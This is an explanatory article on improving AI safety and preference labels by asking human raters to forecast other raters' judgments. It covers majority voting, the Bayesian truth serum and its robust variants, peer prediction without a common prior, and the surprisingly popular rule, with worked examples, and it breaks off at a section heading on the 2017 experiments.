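# Asking human raters to predict other raters' judgments to improve safety and preference labels

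## What is a rater asked to predict, and what can the prediction be used for?

Companies that build chatbots and image generators pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. An item is what a rater judges, such as a chatbot's reply, an image or a pair of replies. Raters mainly produce safety labels and preference data. A safety label records whether, or how far, an item is harmful or breaks a safety rule. Preference data record which of two or more replies a rater prefers. The pool can mean all the raters on a job or the wider population they represent, such as a chatbot's users.

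Normally a rater gives only their own judgment of an item. A researcher can also ask them to predict how other people will judge it. The uses of this prediction range from replacing the label to setting the rater's pay.

### How judgments train and test AI models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and at that stage it reproduces the harmful parts along with the rest. Developers then use human judgments to change its behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Raters first rank possible replies by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several raters judged the same replies, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. Finally, they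 adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

In the simplest version, a rater sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one. The usual reward model scores each reply and calculates the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. If 70 percent of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85. If the developer records only the majority's choice, A wins every time in the data, and training widens the gap as far as the other settings allow. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this method assumes everyone's choices reflect one true set of scores plus noise. When raters really do differ, fitting a single set of scores in effect combines their preferences through a voting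 rule that is hard to see.

Newer methods work differently but still depend on judgments. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot directly on the preference data, without a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups it with other "direct alignment" methods. In constitutional AI, a language model compares the replies using written principles. This costs much less than hiring raters, but someone still has to choose the principles.

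Safety labels also train classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text or images, and serve as the correct answers in safety benchmarks. For *Whose View of Safety?*, a Google project, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people through the website Prolific to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. The pairs came from an earlier contest in which entrants tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The raters covered 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each judged about 50 images, which took 37 minutes on average and paid $22.50. Five harmless pictures served as checks for careless rating.

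Five professional raters with training in safety policy had already judged every image in the contest. In about a third of the contest's pairs, the entrant called the image unsafe and none of the five professionals did. This shows how much a safety label can depend on who rates the image, but it does not measure how many harms the professionals missed, because entrants had a strong incentive to say "unsafe".

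### What a majority vote discards

Majority voting is the standard way to turn several safety judgments into one label, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). An item that 51 of 100 raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that all 100 call unsafe. A model cannot learn from such labels that particular groups see harm where most people see none. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the method of combining judgments determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

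Discarding disagreement among raters can affect how the finished model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Raters of the same reply disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, though this counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between a 4 and a 5. The team then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes, an advantage of roughly 53 percent. Keeping every rating also produces more training records, but that doesn't seem to explain most of the advantage, since averaging leaves only one label per reply and still lowered the score by 0.229. Training only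 on replies where all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039, perhaps because there were so few such replies. A language model did the final scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

Not every dissenting vote is worth preserving. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that when three raters split two to one, the dissenter may have misread the post. Raters also disagree because the item is ambiguous, the instructions are vague, or their principles differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disputes among mental-health experts over AI safety to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. A vote count looks the same in all these cases, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a minority concern, which is a judgment such as "this is harmful" that only a small part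 of the pool holds. Asking the same raters to predict other raters' judgments is one way to get more information from them.

### Three ways to ask about other people

In the most direct version, a rater predicts the judgments of the whole pool. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of faces with ambiguous expressions and gave them a prompt that began "Imagine 100 crowd workers were asked to choose one value". Some raters named the value that most of the others would choose, and some ticked every value that anyone was likely to choose. Others ranked the likely values, or divided 100 tokens among them to show how many workers would pick each, which gives a full forecast in percentages. For a safety label, the question might be "Out of 100 raters, how many will call this reply unsafe?"

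In a group forecast, a rater predicts how members of a named group they don't belong to would answer. Researchers call this vicarious annotation, after work by Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They collected YouTube comments on American cable news and asked Republicans, Democrats and Independents whether each comment offended them and whether people of each of the other two political identities would find it offensive. This gave nine sets of answers, three from groups answering for themselves and six from one group predicting another's answers. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, give the general form of the question as "How would a rater in Z annotate q?", where Z is the group and q the original question. They suggest that if one group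 can reliably predict another's answers, a project can recruit fewer members of the second group. Otherwise, the project has to find a group that can, or recruit from all of them.

A harm-to-others question is less specific, since it names no group and usually asks for no percentage. Rastogi and colleagues first asked raters how harmful or offensive they themselves found an image, and then asked, "How harmful or offensive would any other people find this image", with both answers on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied the comments those raters left and recommended that safety tasks separate harm to oneself from harm to others.

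Small changes in a question's wording can change the right answer. Coyne offers "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" as a sample question about community views. If a quarter of the population would take offence at an item, the right answer to Coyne's question is no, the right answer to a question about "any other people" is arguably yes, and the right forecast of the share offended is 25 percent. A score of 3 out of 4 for harm to others is even harder to interpret, since it might mean that many people would mind somewhat or that a few would mind a great deal. A researcher can check a forecast against a count of votes but has no obvious way to check an answer about unnamed "others".

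### What the answer is good for

The forecast can serve as the label itself, as Chung and colleagues intended. They wanted to know what share of people would see each emotion in a face. Getting a stable share from ordinary votes takes many voters, but if each rater can describe the likely spread of opinion, a handful of raters might be enough. A forecast of how a particular group would judge can likewise replace votes when a project has too few raters from that group.

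Alternatively, the researcher keeps the votes and uses the forecasts to correct the count. The surprisingly popular rule, for example, picks the answer whose actual share of the vote exceeds its forecast share, even if only a minority gave it. A forecast used as a label should be as accurate as possible, but this rule can pick an answer only when the average forecast differs from the vote. Training raters to predict one another better could therefore make their forecasts more useful as labels but less useful for correcting the count.

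Forecasts can also determine pay. Most labelling jobs pay a flat fee, and checks such as the Irish dog catch only raters who fail on obvious items. A borderline reply may have no answer key, so peer prediction schemes base each rater's pay on how their reports compare with those of other raters. The Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards accurate forecasts as well as answers that turn out to be more common than the raters collectively predicted. Such schemes aim to discourage both careless rating and strategic rating, where a rater misreports what they believe to gain money, approval or influence over the result.

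Finally, asking raters to predict other people's judgments may change their own, even if the researcher discards the predictions. A rater who has to consider how strangers would take a joke about their religion may reconsider the joke. The question can then act as a perspective-taking prompt, which is an instruction to consider other people's viewpoints before or while judging. It can have this effect only if it comes before the rater's own judgment. A researcher who wants the rater's first reaction should ask for the rater's own view first, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

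### What makes one label better than another

Whether these predictions improve a label depends on what the label is for. One standard is whether it matches the pool's true distribution of judgments. Chung and colleagues tested this by collecting 50 ordinary answers for each face and measuring how far each estimate was from the distribution of those answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so mistaking a negative expression for a neutral one counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a positive one. By this standard, a percentage is more useful than a yes or no because the goal is to measure the spread of opinion.

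A company with a written safety policy instead wants labels that match a correct answer or a rule. Coyne calls this the extension account of rating, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's 2022 work on its InstructGPT models fits this account. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In an Anthropic project the same year, raters could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the company did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads that as treating raters as independent evidence. Factual questions at least have a correct answer, but the example of the mental-health experts shows that it can be hard to find even among specialists.

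A third standard is whether a label reflects harms that few raters see. Coyne draws on the philosophical view that often only people in a certain position can foresee how a decision will hurt them. Someone who holds this view will want a varied pool of raters more than a proportional one, and will not want the majority to outvote the few who see a harm. A rule that marks an item unsafe whenever any rater objects would meet this standard, since it catches every harm a rater reports, but it would also mark many harmless replies unsafe.

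The last standard is honesty, which requires labels to match what raters believe. Raters can meet this standard and still be mistaken. Honesty matters most on what Coyne calls the authority account, in which a representative pool acts as a "mini-legislature" and its judgments count because of who gave them. On that account, even an accurate forecast is a poor substitute for a label, because predicting someone's judgment does not give that person a say.

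A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. An accurate estimate of the pool's opinion will reproduce any mistakes the pool makes. Raters who follow a policy exactly will miss any harms its writers did not foresee.

In a simple example that works for the different methods, 100 raters read a chatbot's reply to a medical question, and 30 call it unsafe. Each rater also predicts how many of the 100 will call it unsafe, and the average prediction is 15. If these raters are the whole pool, the true share who call the reply unsafe is 30 percent. Neither number shows whether the reply would injure a patient, which is a clinical question. Twice as many raters objected as the group predicted on average. Some of them may know something about the drug in question, but they may equally distrust any medical advice from a machine or have wanted to finish the batch quickly.

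## How does the Bayesian truth serum turn forecasts into payments?

A company that can't check its labels could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this would give raters a reason to hide what they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game in which two players earn points whenever they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, does better to type "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx". Similarly, in the medical example, where 30 of 100 raters call the chatbot's reply unsafe, a rater who objects to the reply but guesses that most others won't would earn more by saying "safe".

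Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 peer prediction method avoids this by converting each answer into a forecast of another rater's answer and paying for the accuracy of that forecast. This requires the company to know in advance how many objections a rater who objects would expect, and how many a rater who doesn't object would expect. Companies rarely know this. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published a year earlier, doesn't require this knowledge because the raters supply the forecasts themselves.

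### The formula

Each rater labels the reply "safe" or "unsafe" and forecasts what share of the pool will choose each label. Preference labeling works the same way, with "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" as the two answers. Once all the answers are in, the company gives each rater two scores.

The information score depends on the rater's answer:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the forecasts for it)

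Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean of 100 forecasts is the hundredth root of their product. The score is positive if the answer is more common than forecast and negative if it is less common. Raters who give the same answer get the same information score, whatever they forecast.

The prediction score depends on the rater's forecast. For each possible answer, the company calculates

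actual share × ln(forecast share / actual share)

and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero, and any other forecast scores less. The rater's total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the company chooses.

Suppose nearly everyone forecasts about 15 percent "unsafe" for the medical reply, so that the geometric mean forecasts are 0.15 for "unsafe" and 0.85 for "safe". Each rater who said "unsafe" gets an information score of ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and each rater who said "safe" gets ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. A rater who forecast 20 percent "unsafe" gets a prediction score of 0.30 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80/0.70) = −0.03. A forecast of 10 percent scores −0.15, and a forecast of 1 percent scores −0.78. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity if even one rater says "unsafe", so a company would have to forbid forecasts of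 0 and 100 percent.

### Why the forecast score uses logarithms

The prediction score is a version of a proper scoring rule. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

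Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a company picks one rater at random and pays a forecaster y dollars if that rater said "unsafe" and 1 − y dollars if not, where y is the forecast. A forecaster who believes that 30 percent will say "unsafe" expects to earn 0.3y + 0.7(1 − y), and so earns the most by reporting zero instead of 30 percent. If the company pays ln(y) or ln(1 − y) instead, the expected payment is 0.3 ln(y) + 0.7 ln(1 − y), which is highest when y is 30 percent. The prediction score applies this logarithmic rule to the whole pool's answers and then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast would earn.

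### From scores to money

With α set to 1, the scores of the whole pool add up to zero, whatever the raters report. The average information score in the pool is the sum, over answers, of actual share × ln(actual share / geometric mean forecast). The average prediction score is the same sum with a minus sign, so the two cancel. They cancel exactly because the information score uses the geometric mean of the forecasts. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses α = 1 to train a language model.

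For example, if all 100 raters forecast exactly 15 percent, each has a prediction score of −0.07. The 30 who said "unsafe" total 0.62 each and the 70 who said "safe" total −0.27 each, so the totals sum to zero apart from rounding. A company that pays 10 cents an item plus 5 cents per point would pay about 13.1 cents to each rater who said "unsafe" and 8.7 cents to each who said "safe". It knows beforehand that the item will cost $10 in total, because the points always sum to zero when α is 1. A drawback of setting α below 1 is that the raters as a group earn more when their forecasts are poor.

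*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reports one experiment that used a simpler rule and paid $25 to each participant whose score was in the top third. This rule is easy to explain, but the theory assumes that people maximise their average score, and someone just below the cut-off might prefer to gamble.

### Why an honest answer should earn more

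Weaver and Prelec use a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions to explain why paying for surprisingly common answers should encourage honesty. They call people who have done so "rule benders" and people who haven't "sticklers". Rule benders think rule bending is more common than sticklers think it is, and both groups know this about each other. A rule bender therefore expects "yes", the honest answer, to be more common than the average forecast, because that average includes the sticklers' low forecasts. By the same reasoning, a stickler expects "no" to be more common than forecast. The argument holds even for people who are in the minority and think they are.

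The Bayesian truth serum requires people to treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people who hold a view give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't.

In the medical example, suppose the 30 raters who object forecast 25 percent and the 70 who don't forecast 12 percent. The geometric means hardly change, at 0.15 for "unsafe" and 0.84 for "safe". A rater who objects expects 25 raters in 100 to object and forecast 25 percent, and the other 75 to forecast 12 percent, which would give a geometric mean forecast of 0.144 for "unsafe". That rater therefore expects to score about ln(0.25/0.144) = 0.55 for answering honestly and −0.12 for saying "safe". For a rater who doesn't object, the same calculation gives 0.02 for an honest "safe" and −0.09 for "unsafe". Both expect to score higher by answering honestly,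 but the second rater would lose only about 0.11 points by lying, compared with 0.67 for the first. A small outside reason to misreport could therefore outweigh the serum's payment for raters with the more expected view.

The proof by Mytsyk and colleagues shows that the information score measures how far one person's answer, if the others believed it, would move them towards the true split of opinion. Suppose a rater who forecast 12 percent learns that a colleague objects to the reply. By Bayes' rule, that rater should now consider it 0.30/0.12 = 2.5 times as likely that exactly 30 percent of the pool objects. For a rater who forecast 25 percent, the factor is only 1.2. The logarithms of these factors average 0.70 across the pool, which is exactly the information score for "unsafe" with these forecasts. Each rater's real evidence is their own view, so from their point of view, reporting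 it honestly is most likely to move others the right way.

Honesty is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else answers and forecasts honestly, no rater can expect to gain by doing anything else. Another equilibrium is for all raters to report the opposite of what they believe, which earns them just as much.

In the medical example, the 70 raters who said "safe" lose money, with a score of −0.19 each, even if they all answered honestly. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a school test, where a wrong answer doesn't show that the student wanted to be wrong. A low score on one item is no evidence of lying, and a company that dismissed raters for it would be dismissing them for holding the less surprising opinion.

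### Where the argument can fail

These are mathematical results about idealised raters. As restated in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), Prelec's theorem requires four assumptions besides the other raters answering honestly. Raters share a common prior, meaning that before forming a view of the item, they all have the same beliefs about how the pool might split. No rater's view is more informative about the pool than any other's. The pool is large, and raters form their views independently, given the pool's true split.

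With too few raters, the Bayesian truth serum can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example, put here in terms of safety labels. Raters object to one kind of reply 80 percent of the time and to another kind 10 percent of the time, and they all know that 70 percent of replies are of the first kind. A rater who objects therefore estimates a 76 percent chance that another rater objects, while a rater who doesn't object estimates 34 percent. In a very large pool, by the paper's calculation, a rater who objects can expect a score of 0.19 for saying so and −0.24 for denying it. In a pool of three, the same rater can expect −0.45 for telling the truth and 0.30 for lying.

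The reversal happens because the formula estimates the share of "unsafe" answers from very little data. In Prelec's version for finite pools, the company scores a rater against each colleague in turn and leaves both of their answers out of the count. With three raters, that leaves one answer, plus an adjustment that prevents shares of zero, so the estimated share is either one third or two thirds. Whichever answer the remaining rater gave, that rater would have forecast a higher share than the estimate, so "unsafe" looks surprisingly rare.

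Weaver and Prelec write that honesty is the best choice on average even in very small pools, but this example shows that this can't be true for every prior. The number of raters needed depends on the prior, which the company doesn't know. Mytsyk and colleagues use pools of 64 answers and don't claim a guarantee at that size. Safety projects often have fewer. For example, Google's *Whose View of Safety?* project collected roughly 32 judgments per image.

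Dishonest or careless colleagues can lower a careful rater's score. Suppose 60 of the 100 raters click "safe" without reading the medical reply, and 30 percent of the other 40 object, so 12 percent of the pool answers "unsafe". If the geometric mean forecast is still 15 percent, a careful rater who objects scores ln(0.12/0.15) = −0.22, while the raters who never read the reply score 0.03. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers still earn more in a large pool where a fixed proportion of raters always give the same answer, provided that everyone allows for this in their forecasts. Honest raters can lose out when raters forecast the answers of a careful pool but the actual pool is not careful.

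If all raters share a prior and learn only their own view, those with the same view must make the same forecast, so the forecasts on a yes-or-no item would take just two values, like the 25 and 12 percent above. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that forecasts by like-minded people vary considerably in practice. They also doubt that people ever have a "prior" belief about an opinion question that is not influenced by their own opinion. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, say they know of no setting where it's reasonable to assume that people who observe the same thing end up with the same beliefs.

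This matters most for raters who know that they are unusual. A rater might object to the medical reply but consider themselves far more cautious about medicine than most people. They might expect only 5 percent of the pool to object and the average forecast to be 15 percent. They would then expect to score ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.10 for saying "unsafe" and 0.11 for saying "safe". A nurse who recognises a dangerous dose may also expect few objections, but will expect the other raters to forecast even fewer, so the nurse can expect a higher score for answering honestly.

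Raters from different groups can have different priors about what other people find harmful, because their experience differs. Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a religious minority, and a chatbot's reply includes a joke about their religion. The members expect half their group and nobody else to call the reply unsafe, so they forecast 10 percent. The other 80 raters forecast 25 percent, and the members know that outsiders overestimate how easily the group takes offence. A member can then expect the geometric mean forecast for "unsafe" to be about 0.208. "Unsafe" would score ln(0.10/0.208) = −0.73 and "safe" would score 0.15. A member who is hurt by the joke, and who is right about how the pool will vote, therefore earns more by calling it safe.

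If the outsiders forecast 5 percent instead, "unsafe" would score about 0.56. This would reward members who object to the joke, but members who don't mind it and also expect ten objections would earn more by saying "unsafe" too. In both cases, the higher-paying answer depends on whether outsiders overestimate or underestimate the number of objections, not on the rater's own view. The serum is therefore least reliable on items where groups see harm differently.

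Lehmann reports that public datasets often show people starting from very different priors. A company could test for this with the answers and forecasts that the serum collects, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. A company could also score each group only against its own members, whose priors are probably more alike. But the Google project collected so few judgments per image that it would have had only about one rater per image for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity.

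### A version for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes first published their robust version of the serum in 2012. They designed it to work with three or more raters, who still give an answer and a forecast. Suppose the company wants to pay a rater called Ana and picks two others, Ben and Carla.

The company starts from Ben's forecast, say 15 percent "unsafe", and moves it toward Ana's answer. If Ana said "unsafe", it moves up to 30 percent, and if she said "safe", it moves down to zero. The move equals Ben's forecast or 100 percent minus Ben's forecast, whichever is smaller, so the result stays between 0 and 100 percent. Witkowski and Parkes call this result a "shadow" belief. The company scores the shadow belief against Carla's answer, as if it were Ana's forecast. It then scores Ana's actual forecast the same way and adds the two scores.

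Both scores use the quadratic scoring rule, under which a forecast y earns 2y − y² if Carla said "unsafe" and 1 − y² if Carla said "safe". The rule is strictly proper and, unlike the logarithmic rule, always gives the higher expected score to whichever of two forecasts is closer to Ana's belief. If she believes the chance that Carla said "unsafe" is p, forecasting y instead of p lowers her expected score by (p − y)². The shadow forecasts of 0 and 30 percent are equally far from 15 percent, so Ana should say "unsafe" if she thinks the chance is above 15 percent and "safe" if she thinks it is below.

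If Ana puts the chance at 25 percent, "unsafe" earns her 0.81 on average and "safe" earns 0.75. If she puts it at 10 percent, "unsafe" earns 0.87 and "safe" earns 0.90.

Ana never sees Ben's forecast, but her belief will still be on the right side of it. Ben bases his forecast on the common prior and his own view. Someone who also knew Ana's view would make a higher estimate than Ben's if she objects and a lower one if she doesn't. This is true whichever view Ben holds, so Ana can answer honestly without knowing what he said. In the three-rater case where the original serum rewarded lying, a rater who objects now expects an information score of 0.79 for honesty and 0.66 for lying.

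The total is always between 0 and 2, so nobody owes the company money, and forecasts of 0 or 100 percent no longer produce infinite scores. But if Ben makes either of those forecasts, the company can't move it in either direction, so Ana earns the same for both answers. Many raters might forecast zero for a reply that looks harmless, and the few who notice something wrong would then have no financial reason to say so.

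The robust version works only for yes-or-no questions. Radanovic and Faltings study questions with more than two possible answers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, and Lehmann credits them with a method for such questions that also needs only three raters. More possible answers require more forecasting, so on the Google project's scale from 0 to 4, each rater would have to forecast five percentages for every image.

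The robust version also assumes a common prior, so it fails on the joke about religion too. If Ana belongs to the minority and expects 10 percent of the pool to object, while Ben is an outsider who forecasts 25 percent, she expects a higher payment for answering "safe" even if the joke offends her.

### Doing without a common prior

Lehmann writes that *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, by Zhang and Chen, showed that honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if the designer assumes something about how people form beliefs. Later schemes mostly replace the common prior with an assumption that may be easier to satisfy.

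In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes ask each rater for a forecast before they see the item and a report afterwards. In the simplest form, both are forecasts of another rater's answer, and the company infers the rater's view from whether the forecast rises or falls. A member of the religious minority who forecasts a 5 percent chance that another rater will object, then raises it to 10 percent after seeing the item, counts as objecting, whatever outsiders believe. Because the company compares each rater's forecast only with their own earlier one, raters' priors can differ by any amount.

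Inferring a rater's answer from a change in their forecast suits hotel reviews better than safety labels. In the model, a guest learns only about their own stay between the two forecasts. A rater who reads a chatbot's reply learns what it says, and can see that it will upset other people without being upset by it. This rater's forecast of the share of people who object might rise from 5 to 40 percent, and the company would wrongly record an objection from the rater. The other version asks for a forecast beforehand and an ordinary answer afterwards, but it also relies on the rater's view and expectations moving together.

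The Peer Truth Serum of Faltings and colleagues drops both forecasts. It pays raters for matching another rater's answer, and pays more if that answer has been rare so far. Raters with the same view can hold different beliefs about how common each answer is, as long as holding a view raises their estimate for that answer by a larger factor than their estimate for any other. In its main form, the scheme still needs a common prior, which the company approximates by publishing the running totals. For safety labels, this means showing raters how earlier raters voted on the same item, which could influence their judgment.

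A variant called the divergence-based truth serum penalises raters whose answers and forecasts don't fit together. Sources disagree about whether it requires raters to have a common prior. Lehmann says it needs neither a common prior nor a large pool of raters. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), which developed the same scheme independently, presents it as a method for cases where raters have a common prior that the company doesn't know. On that reading, it wouldn't help with groups whose priors differ.

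Other researchers have replaced the formula with bets. In the Bayesian market that Lehmann describes, raters could buy or sell an asset that pays one cent for each percent of raters who answer "unsafe". At a price of 15 cents, anyone who expects more than 15% to answer "unsafe" should buy, and buying counts as answering "unsafe". This is much easier to explain than a ratio of logarithms, but the original market assumes that raters share a common prior. Baillon and Xu showed in 2021 that a more complicated set of bets can reveal people's views without that assumption. Both methods work only for yes-or-no questions.

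Choice-matching, another alternative in Lehmann's review, adds a second question whose answers the company can check. It rewards each rater partly for how well others who gave the same main answer do on the second question. This works only if raters expect answers to the two questions to go together. In a Warsaw study that paired support for solar panels with spending on reforestation, 54 percent of people surveyed thought the two went together, while 25 percent thought that people who wanted more of one would want less of the other.

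## How does the surprisingly popular rule overturn a majority, and how often is it right?

The answers and forecasts that the Bayesian truth serum collects can also correct the label. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed the surprisingly popular rule for questions that most people may get wrong. The rule picks the answer whose share of the vote is higher than raters' average forecast of that share.

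Their main example is the statement "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania". The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, and people who say no also expect most others to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, so the rule picks "no". For "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina", which is true, "yes" gets more votes than forecast, so the rule agrees with the majority.

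In the medical example, 30 percent of raters vote "unsafe" but the average forecast is only 15 percent, so the rule labels the reply unsafe even though 70 percent of raters disagree. To win under this rule, an answer needs only to exceed its average forecast, which varies from item to item, instead of getting half the votes. If the average forecast had been 35 percent, "unsafe" would have lost with the same 30 percent of the votes.

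### Why the correct answer should beat its forecast

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. In the actual world, 60 percent of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In a world where it was the capital, 90 percent would answer "yes". People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their forecasts for "yes" fall between 60 and 90 percent. The actual vote of 60 percent is at the bottom of that range, so "yes" gets fewer votes than forecast.

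The same reasoning applies to the medical reply. Suppose raters know that 30 percent of them object to dangerous replies of this kind, that 4 percent object to harmless ones, and that 37 percent of such replies are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a rater who objects should put the chance that the reply is dangerous at 81 percent, and should forecast 0.81 × 30 + 0.19 × 4 = 25 percent "unsafe" votes. A rater who sees nothing wrong should put the chance at 30 percent and forecast 12 percent. If the reply is dangerous, 30 percent vote "unsafe", which is above the average forecast of about 16 percent, so the rule labels it "unsafe". If it's harmless, 4 percent vote "unsafe", which is below the average forecast of about 12 percent, so the rule labels it "safe". A majority vote would label the reply "safe" in both cases, so it would never catch a dangerous one.

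The proof for two answers starts by showing that the correct answer gets more votes than it would get if it were wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, as long as people who vote for an answer think it more likely than people who don't. Each person's forecast for the correct answer is then

p × (its vote share if correct) + (1 − p) × (its vote share if wrong)

where p is the probability that this person gives to the answer being correct. The share "if correct" is the actual share, and it is also the larger of the two. So nobody forecasts more than the actual share, and anyone with any doubt forecasts less. The average forecast for the correct answer is therefore too low, which means that the average forecast for the wrong answer is too high.

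Prelec and colleagues prove that a simpler remedy, asking people how confident they are and giving confident votes more weight, can't work in general. They use idealised versions of the two capital questions. In both, two thirds of people say yes and are 67 percent sure, and one third say no and are 83 percent sure. The correct answer is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But the average forecast for "yes" does differ, working out at 81 percent for Philadelphia and 42 percent for Columbia.

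The theorem relies on much the same assumptions as the Bayesian truth serum, except that the pool of respondents must be infinite rather than just large. It also assumes that nobody misreports to influence the result, and that the question has one correct answer, or at least one that best fits the available evidence.

The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule assumes only that evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is true than when it is false. Older theories of voting make a stronger assumption, that the most widely available evidence points to the truth, as McCoy and Prelec (2017) explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. In their example, 80 percent of people see evidence for answer A if A is true, and 70 percent see it even if B is true. When B is true, 70 percent vote for A, fewer than the average forecast of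 about 75 percent, so the rule picks B.

That five-point gap is enough for the rule to pick the right answer in an infinite pool of raters. With 30 raters, chance typically moves the vote share by about eight points, so the rule would often be wrong.

The rule would still work if raters forecast the vote for whichever world seems more likely, instead of averaging over both as the theory assumes, because the correct answer would still get more votes than forecast. But raters who find forecasting too hard may just say 50 percent, which pulls the result toward the majority vote. In the medical example, if 43 of the 100 raters forecast 50 percent and the rest forecast 15, the average forecast rises just above 30 percent and the label goes back to "safe".

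### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, several can beat their forecasts at once. Prelec and colleagues then calculate a "prediction-normalised vote" for each answer k:

vote share of k × sum over all answers j of g(j|k) / g(k|j)

Here g(j|k) is the average vote share that people who chose answer k predicted for answer j. The answer with the highest result wins.

If people share a prior, the sum equals 1/p(k), where p(k) is the share of votes they would expect k to get before forming any view of the item. The normalised vote is therefore the actual share divided by the share expected in advance. This holds because the chance that one person votes k and another votes j is the same in either order, so p(k) × g(j|k) = p(j) × g(k|j). Each ratio in the sum therefore equals p(j)/p(k), and all the p(j) add up to 1. For the medical reply, with forecasts of 25 and 12 percent,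 "unsafe" gets a normalised vote of 0.30 × (1 + 0.75/0.12) = 2.18 and "safe" gets 0.70 × (1 + 0.12/0.75) = 0.81.

Suppose a company adds a third label, "needs a warning", and gets these invented results:

| Label | Votes | Forecast by "safe" voters | Forecast by "warning" voters | Forecast by "unsafe" voters | Average forecast | Normalised vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 74% | 64% | 50% | 67.9% | 0.86 |
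| Needs a warning | 25% | 20% | 27% | 25% | 22.5% | 1.14 |
| Unsafe | 15% | 6% | 9% | 25% | 9.6% | 1.82 |

"Needs a warning" and "unsafe" both received a larger share of votes than raters had forecast. The winner under the normalised vote is "unsafe", which only 15 percent of raters chose. This result depends heavily on a few small forecasts. If "safe" voters had forecast 3 percent "unsafe" instead of 6, the score for "unsafe" would have risen from 1.8 to 3.1.

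The formula also requires that people who vote for an answer give that answer a higher probability than other voters do. Prelec and colleagues give a case where this fails. One group gives the correct answer a 40 percent chance and votes for it because it considers each alternative less likely. Another group gives the correct answer a 45 percent chance but votes for a different answer, which it gives 55 percent. The formula would choose the second group's wrong answer.

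### The 2017 experiments

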